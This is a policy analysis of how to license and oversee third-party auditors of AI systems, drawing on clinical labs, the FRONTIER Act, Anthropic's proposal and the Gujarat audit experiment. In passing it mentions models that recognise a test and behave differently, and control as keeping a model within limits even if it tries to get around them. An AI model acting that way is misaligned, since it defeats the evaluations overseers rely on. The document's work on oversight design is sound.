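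Frontier evaluators could face the same double burden, because they often build their own tests. A government might first approve the evaluator and then require separate approval for every new method. The second requirement could be far more onerous than the first for an evaluator that revises its tests with each generation of models.

### A complexity scale for AI audits

An accreditor could adapt CLIA's scoring system for AI auditors by scoring each kind of audit on how much knowledge it requires, whether a settled procedure exists, whether there are known cases to check the auditor against, and how much judgement the conclusion needs. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools would score low because the city's rules specify how to compare the rates at which a tool selects people of different sexes and races. A management review under ISO/IEC 42001 would fall in the middle, and testing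 whether a model would help someone build a weapon would score near the top on every criterion.

Computing power is a poor guide to how hard an audit will be, though it would be easier to measure and lawmakers already use it to define frontier developers. Almost anyone could check whether a frontier developer has published its safety framework, while a small company's medical chatbot might be very hard to test.

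AI audits are harder to sort into tiers than blood tests, partly because they are less standardized. A throat-swab kit works much the same in every office, so the FDA can assign it to a tier once for the whole country. An AI audit varies with the system, the access its developer allows and the question the client wants answered, so two audits with the same name may need quite different skills.

An AI audit placed in the wrong tier is also harder to detect than a misclassified lab test. A proficiency-testing provider knows what is in each sample it sends out, so it would notice if many labs got a supposedly simple test wrong. For most frontier evaluations, nobody knows the right answer in advance. An accreditor could plant a fault in a model and see which auditors find it, but an auditor that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones.

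Many blood tests have become easier over time, so regulators could move them to a lighter tier. An AI test can become harder to interpret even if the test doesn't change, for instance when a newer model recognises it and behaves differently. Regulators would then have to move some audits up a tier, perhaps at short notice, and auditors approved only for the lighter tier would lose that work.

The scale would also need to treat difficulty and harm separately. Waived blood tests include some HIV tests and a clotting test that doctors use to set doses of blood thinners. Both are easy to run, but a wrong result can seriously harm a patient. Similarly, a simple bias calculation can affect thousands of job applicants. Such an audit may not need an expert, but someone does need to check that the auditor followed the procedure. Waived tests rarely get that check under CLIA.

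If clients could choose between tiers, auditors would have a reason to simplify a difficult audit until it qualified for the lightest tier. A manufacturer that wants a waiver for a simplified blood test must normally give the FDA studies showing that the test is easy to use and has little risk of error, unless the FDA has cleared it for home use. For most AI audits, there is no agreed way to show that a simplified version still finds what the full one would.

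## Designs that keep entry open and accreditation independent

Two mistakes caused most of the damage in the older schemes. Governments made approval compulsory before they knew how many organisations would get it, and auditors depended for income on the companies they checked. Some remedies for one mistake make the other worse. For example, a strict test of independence further reduces an already small number of auditors.

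### Register first, license later

The least restrictive way to start is to open a register that any auditor can join and, some years later, require a licence for the riskiest work. The register shows the government how many auditors exist and what they do, so it can set a licensing deadline that auditors can meet. The EU set its deadline for medical devices without this information and later had to extend thousands of old certificates.

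California's criteria for IVOs are due a year before registration becomes compulsory, so the agency will write them without the information a full register would provide.

A register may also make audit mandates easier to pass. Legislators removed outside audit requirements from four other California AI bills, according to the July 2026 committee analysis in GovBuddy's record of SB 813. One of those bills became the state's law on frontier developers' safety frameworks. Industry groups had objected that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", and committee staff inferred that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit. In September the Governor signed the register into law, along with a bill requiring audits of companion chatbots. That fits the staff's explanation, though child safety bills are also easier to pass than most.

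The drawback is that careless auditors can advertise an official number until licensing begins. That is tolerable for bias audits of hiring tools, but less so for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because the developer chooses the evaluator during that period.

### Approval by specialty

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme in which all auditors would first show a basic grasp of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. They could then add endorsements in particular fields, such as information security, biosecurity, or control, which means keeping a model within limits even if it acts to get around them. A single licence for all AI auditing would instead require a biosecurity expert to understand corporate governance and an accountant to know how to test a model for deception.

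A firm would qualify through its accredited staff and its quality management system. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, and governments could require accredited firms only for certain purposes, such as their own purchases.

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside evaluation of frontier models. They suggest recruiting evaluators from universities, where many researchers already have the technical skills and might welcome the income. Some will hope for a job at a developer, so a recruitment programme would need rules on moving between evaluation work and developer jobs.

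Clinical laboratories have the longest experience with tiers. Their lightest tier kept small sites open, while the inspected tiers shrank. Specialty endorsements could split a market into several small monopolies even though it looks open. In a field of a few hundred people with six endorsements, only one or two organisations may hold each endorsement, so an accreditor should count auditors separately for each specialty.

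### Provisional licences

New firms often need approval before they can get the experience that approval requires. A provisional licence lets a firm gain experience under supervision for a year or two before it has to meet the full standard.

The evidence on provisional licences is thin, because the figures on American adoption agencies don't show whether the small ones with temporary accreditation later qualified or closed. The drawbacks of these licences are that the public relies on less proven auditors for a time, and that the supervisor may be a competitor with little wish to see the newcomer succeed.

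The FRONTIER Act has no provisional licence, so a newcomer that couldn't yet pass the full test would have to start as somebody's subcontractor.

### Fees and start-up money

Charging fees in proportion to revenue keeps accreditation from burdening small auditors most. In a hypothetical market worth $50 million a year, two large auditors hold 30% each, eight small ones hold 5% each, and their regulator costs $1 million a year. Equal fees would be $100,000 each, which is 4% of a small auditor's revenue and 0.7% of a large one's. A fee of 2% of revenue would raise the same total and halve each small auditor's bill.

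Accreditation fees have to be proportional to a firm's size, and basing them on revenue doesn't guarantee this. The first national accreditor of American adoption agencies based its fee on revenue but still charged small agencies far more per adoption. Lowering the fee also doesn't reduce the staff time and record-keeping that accreditation requires, which may cost a small firm more than the fee.

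It would be simpler to charge frontier auditors nothing and bill the developers, much as the PCAOB bills listed companies. That would also remove the risk of a fee spiral. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, would make large developers pay the cost of their own registration, and its licensing provisions set no fee for IVOs.

Public money could also pay new firms' costs of entry. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed "resources and funding for nascent organizations seeking to become evaluators", according to the committee analysis of SB 813. In the entry model, a subsidy that covered the yearly cost of approval would bring back every firm that the cost had driven out, but only for as long as the government kept paying. A single grant helps firms get started but doesn't cover the continuing cost of staying approved. Officials would also choose who gets the money, so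 they could quietly favour evaluators they like.

### One licence is enough to start the clock

The FRONTIER Act sets its deadline for retaining an IVO so that developers should have one available to hire. A very large developer must retain an IVO within a year of the date on which the Under Secretary "first licenses an IVO with capacity to accept an engagement". A company that becomes a very large developer later has at least 90 days.

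On a literal reading, one firm with room for one client is enough to satisfy the clause. Suppose there are five very large developers and a year later the first IVO is still the only one. If it can take only one client, the other four face penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the section on IVOs contains no waiver.

If the firm has grown enough to serve all five, it has a monopoly, and its customers are required to buy. The section doesn't limit what an IVO may charge, and a developer facing up to $365 million a year in penalties would accept almost any price below that amount.

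A monopoly does have one advantage, because an auditor doesn't need to please clients who can't replace it. But the government couldn't replace it either. The countdown to developers' duty to retain an IVO starts with the first licence, and the clause doesn't stop it if the Under Secretary later revokes that licence. Developers would still have to retain an IVO when none existed, which would make officials even more reluctant to revoke the licence.

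The Under Secretary could avoid this outcome by licensing several firms together, or a regulation might avoid it by defining capacity more sensibly. But under the bill's timetable, GAO's reports on the IVO market would give little warning. Licensing rules are due about six months after enactment. If the first licence came three months after that, the duty would begin in month 21. GAO's first report is due in month 12, when there might be only one licence, three months old. Its second is due in month 24, when the duty would already have begun. GAO must describe barriers to entry, but the bill calls for recommendations only on independence from the AI industry.

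A better trigger would be based on capacity across the market. The duty could begin a year after at least three unconnected IVOs together had the capacity to assess every very large developer. But an official could then postpone the duty indefinitely by never issuing the third licence. A fallback date would prevent this, provided that a government institute could do the assessments until enough IVOs existed.

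### Subcontracting to specialists

The bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while staying responsible for the whole. A firm with three biosecurity experts could therefore work on frontier models without its own licence, and a generalist firm could qualify without hiring experts in every field.

Small specialists would not get very good terms. An applicant must name its proposed subcontractors in its licensing plan, so firms founded later would depend on an IVO's willingness to change that plan. Because the IVO could lose its licence over a subcontractor's mistake, it will probably prefer organisations it already knows.

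Subcontractors may also face a legal risk that the IVO does not. The bill passes the IVO's obligations down to them, but its protection from lawsuits mentions only the licensed IVO. A subcontractor could argue that it is protected too, because the bill says it stands "in the place of the retaining IVO". If a court disagreed, a five-person specialist firm could be sued over a catastrophe while the large firm that hired it was immune. Adding one sentence to the bill would settle whether subcontractors are protected.

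Brundage and colleagues worry that a licensed firm could act as a front while a subcontractor does all the work. They note that requiring the lead auditor to sign has improved results in financial auditing, and the FRONTIER Act requires such a signature. They favour legal protection only for auditors who follow good practice, and they warn against arrangements in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

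### The Gujarat experiment

None of these rules stops a client from rewarding a lenient auditor. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, run with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The auditors were in effect already accredited. Their teams needed relevant degrees and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose certification for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit that typically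 cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The old rules continued to apply to 240 of them. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
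- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust from boilers, and most of their readings were just below it. Back-checks at the same plants found 59% of readings above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%.

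Some cheating continued under the new rules. Auditors' soot and dust readings fell just below the limit 39% of the time, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

Nine of the 42 audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second. These firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied. Better auditors can't explain that difference, so the rules must have changed how the firms behaved.

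Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was clear only for water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator. A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. Limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, which is still statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

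In a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues estimated the extra cost at about $580 per plant per year, including $180 for back-checks. They valued the avoided pollution at about $7,275, using the charges that China and Colombia levy on polluters. Because both figures were rough, they could not rule out that the scheme had no net benefit.

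The companion report also describes a trial of more frequent government inspections. Inspectors visited one group of plants 3.1 times a year instead of 1.4, and the regulator issued more than twice as many citations. Pollution fell by about half as much as in the audit experiment, and in the preliminary analysis the fall could have been due to chance.

Duflo and colleagues tested the audit changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests the bonuses mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise that change. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win clients. If the fee didn't cover the work, an honest auditor would lose money. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its randomly assigned auditor.

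### What carries over to five developers

Accreditation, a limit on repeat audits and the threat of losing certification did not make Gujarat's auditors honest. That finding probably applies to AI auditing too, because it concerns incentives. The remedy would have to be adapted to the AI assurance market, which has so few auditors and clients.

Random assignment protects independence less when the pool of auditors is small. If only four evaluators could do the job, and the rules excluded the developer's previous auditor and the one that had advised it, two would remain, and the developer could build relationships with both. A draw from the whole pool would also sometimes send a specialist in AI deception to test for biological risks, so the assigner would need a separate draw for each specialty.

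Back-checks would be scarce too. If five developers each had two reports a year, a 20% rate would mean checking two of the ten. An auditor that wrote two reports a year would have a 64% chance (0.8²) of avoiding a check in a given year and a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of avoiding one for three years. Two results a year would also be too few to base pay on fairly. The overseer would have to recheck part of every report instead.

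It is also less clear what a recheck of an AI audit should measure. The colleges in Gujarat sampled the same boilers and outlets as the auditors, with the same methods. A second AI evaluator could expose invented or careless results by rerunning tests on a saved copy of the model, but would find it harder to tell whether the auditor had chosen the right tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. That would reveal erratic judgement, but not problems that all the auditors overlook.

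Fees are only one thing a developer can offer an evaluator, which may also want research access, other contracts or jobs for its staff. Central payment should therefore come with a ban on evaluators doing other paid work for the developer, and with a right to the access they need. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to give IVOs timely access to the records, staff and systems they need.

In Gujarat, accurate reports mattered because the regulator could act on them, and it sometimes cut off a plant's water and electricity. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use. If officials never used that power, making audits more honest would probably change little.

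### Pooled money without assignment

Anthropic's proposal adopts only part of the Gujarat design. According to the committee analysis in GovBuddy's record, the company wants governments to fund evaluators, or to arrange pooled funding, so that evaluators remain "financially independent of any given developer". But each developer would still have to "engage" an evaluator, so it could look for a lenient one, as Duflo and colleagues expected plants to do if they could still choose their auditors.

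Other parts of the proposal would limit the damage. The evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report and state any disagreements in a published review. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish nearly anything, including complaints about the developer's conduct. Outsiders could compare a lenient review with the risk report, but they would not see any evidence the evaluator chose to ignore.

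Pooled funding solves the problem of specialist auditors depending on a few clients, which a limit on fees from any one client can't solve. Rules for financial auditors often treat a client as too important once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that works only for five frontier developers must get at least 20% of its fees from one of them. It would need seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%, and ten to stay within 10%. A strict limit would therefore exclude specialists and leave the work to large firms with other income. Brundage and colleagues recognise the difficulty and suggest that AI may need a higher threshold.

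They also list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and business customers, but recommend none because the evidence is limited. They think insurers deserve particular attention, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But the policy limit caps those losses, and the worst AI disasters could cost far more than any insurer would agree to cover.

A pool also gives whoever runs it power over every auditor. If developers contributed voluntarily, the largest ones could threaten to withdraw after a harsh report. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but somebody would still have to set the fees and assign the auditors.

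### Who oversees the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would write standards, subject to final government approval, and inspect auditors' work, partly by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could also fine auditors. As a private body, it could pay staff more than a government can, which would help it compete with developers for the same people.

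To prevent capture, much of the accreditation body's board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and its funding would come from several sources. More than one government could appoint and remove board members, so no single government could easily turn the body against an evaluator it disliked.

These aims are sound but lack numbers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is more precise, requiring exactly two of the PCAOB's five members to be current or former certified public accountants. An AI accreditation board could reserve two of seven seats for people from developers or audit firms and require that the other five members have not worked for either in the previous three years.

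The PCAOB seems to have pushed out weak auditors, but the BF Borgers fraud and the KPMG leak both happened under its oversight, so its record only moderately supports the model. Shared control between governments is less proven, and the governments could deadlock over whether to accredit an evaluator from a rival country.

Such a body would probably need legislation and take years to build. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want developers, insurers, investors and charities to pay for regular public reports on how many auditors there are and how good their work is. The reports would cost little, and governments need the same information before they can sensibly set a date for licensing.

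### Public evaluators for the most sensitive tests

A government could instead do some of the testing itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared auditing in nine high-risk areas, mostly American, to see where public bodies do the work. They found more public involvement where potential harm to outsiders was greater and less certain, where claims were costly to verify, and where auditors had to handle sensitive information. Public involvement was also more common in industries with few firms.

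In aviation safety, public bodies help design the audits, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors do the checking, and public bodies only oversee the auditors.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could review governance and security, and test models from the outside. For some of this work, a public body would choose auditors from a pool based on their expertise. Public budgets and industry fees would fund the system.

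This division suits tests that involve classified information, which a government can't hand to a pool of private firms. It also provides a fallback when private auditors are scarce.

The study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because Stein and colleagues describe who does the auditing in each industry but don't measure how well it works. They assume that a scheme works well when the type of auditor suits the industry's risks. Some of their measures are also crude, such as counting news search results to judge how much the public cares about a risk.

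Public testing has its own drawbacks. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of staff for it, whereas the European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 in August 2026. A government may also go easy on a domestic company it wants to succeed. And each test it takes over leaves less work for private evaluators, who need a steady income to stay in the field. It therefore makes sense to reserve tests for the state only when they depend on secrets.

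### A scheme for ten auditors and five developers

Suppose ten approved auditors serve five very large developers, each of which needs a full assessment every six months. The figures that follow are invented.

Five of the auditors hold full licences and can lead an assessment. Three hold specialist approvals, and two hold provisional licences. Each lead auditor can handle two developers at once, so the five can handle ten in total. A provisional auditor works on two assessments under a lead auditor, and then the oversight board decides whether to grant it a full licence. If the board misses its deadline, the provisional licence continues.

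The board randomly assigns each developer a lead auditor for a two-year term. It excludes the developer's previous lead auditor and any firm that has done other paid work for the developer in the past three years. When large British companies rotated auditors, they mostly moved from one Big Four firm to another, but under this design the developer doesn't choose the replacement. The lead auditor chooses specialists for its team from the approved list.

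A government institute uses public money to run the tests that need classified information. A levy on the five developers, proportional to what each spends on AI development, pays for everything else.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Ten assessments at $3 million each | $30 million |
| Partial rechecks of all ten reports, and full repeats of two | $3 million |
| Oversight board | $5 million |
| Grants for new auditors | $2 million |
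| Total | $40 million |

The shortage is of people, not money. Even if all five developers had spent only the FRONTIER Act's minimum of $10 billion over three years, the levy would take 0.24% of their yearly spending.

The duty to have an assessment begins one year after three unconnected lead auditors have the capacity to assess all five developers, or two years after the law passes, whichever comes first. If the two-year deadline comes first, the government institute assesses any developer that has no auditor.

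The board publishes five measures every quarter. If any measure crosses its threshold, the board has 90 days to explain why and propose a remedy.

| Measure | Expected | A review begins at | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead auditors available for work | 5 | 3 | Three have room for six developers, but if one more left, there would be room for only four |
| Lead auditors eligible for a given developer | 3 or 4 | 1 | A draw from one isn't random |
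| Concentration index (HHI) for lead assessments | 2,000 | Above 3,000 | Two firms may have most of the work even if five hold licences |
| Time since a new auditor last gained a full licence | Under 2 years | 3 years | Approval may have become too hard or too slow |
| Serious faults that rechecks find | A few a year | None in 3 years | The checkers may have become lenient |

The concentration index can rise even when the number of licences stays the same. If each of the five lead auditors has one developer, the index is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them have two developers each, a third has one and the others have none, it is 40² + 40² + 20² = 3,600, even though all five firms would still be on the official list.

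The last measure is included because perfect results should arouse suspicion. If one report in ten contained a serious fault, and rechecks always found it, the chance of finding none in 30 reports would be about 4% (0.9³⁰). The auditors might really have become that good, so someone outside the scheme should repeat a few of the rechecks.

Now suppose that one lead auditor loses its licence and a consultancy that advises developer A buys another. Four lead auditors remain, which is above the market-wide threshold. But developer A can't use the firm with the consulting tie or its own previous auditor, so its auditor is drawn from the other two. If one of those two takes on other paid work for developer A, only one is left, which triggers a review even though the market still has four lead auditors.

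The board could respond to the shortage by promoting a provisional auditor early, if its work had been good enough, or by accepting an auditor that another country had approved under equally strict rules. It could also let the previous auditor stay for six months, with a full repeat of its next report. If no suitable auditor were available, the government institute would take over. Developer A could not choose its own auditor in the meantime, because a developer could then create a shortage by offering work to every auditor it wanted to avoid.
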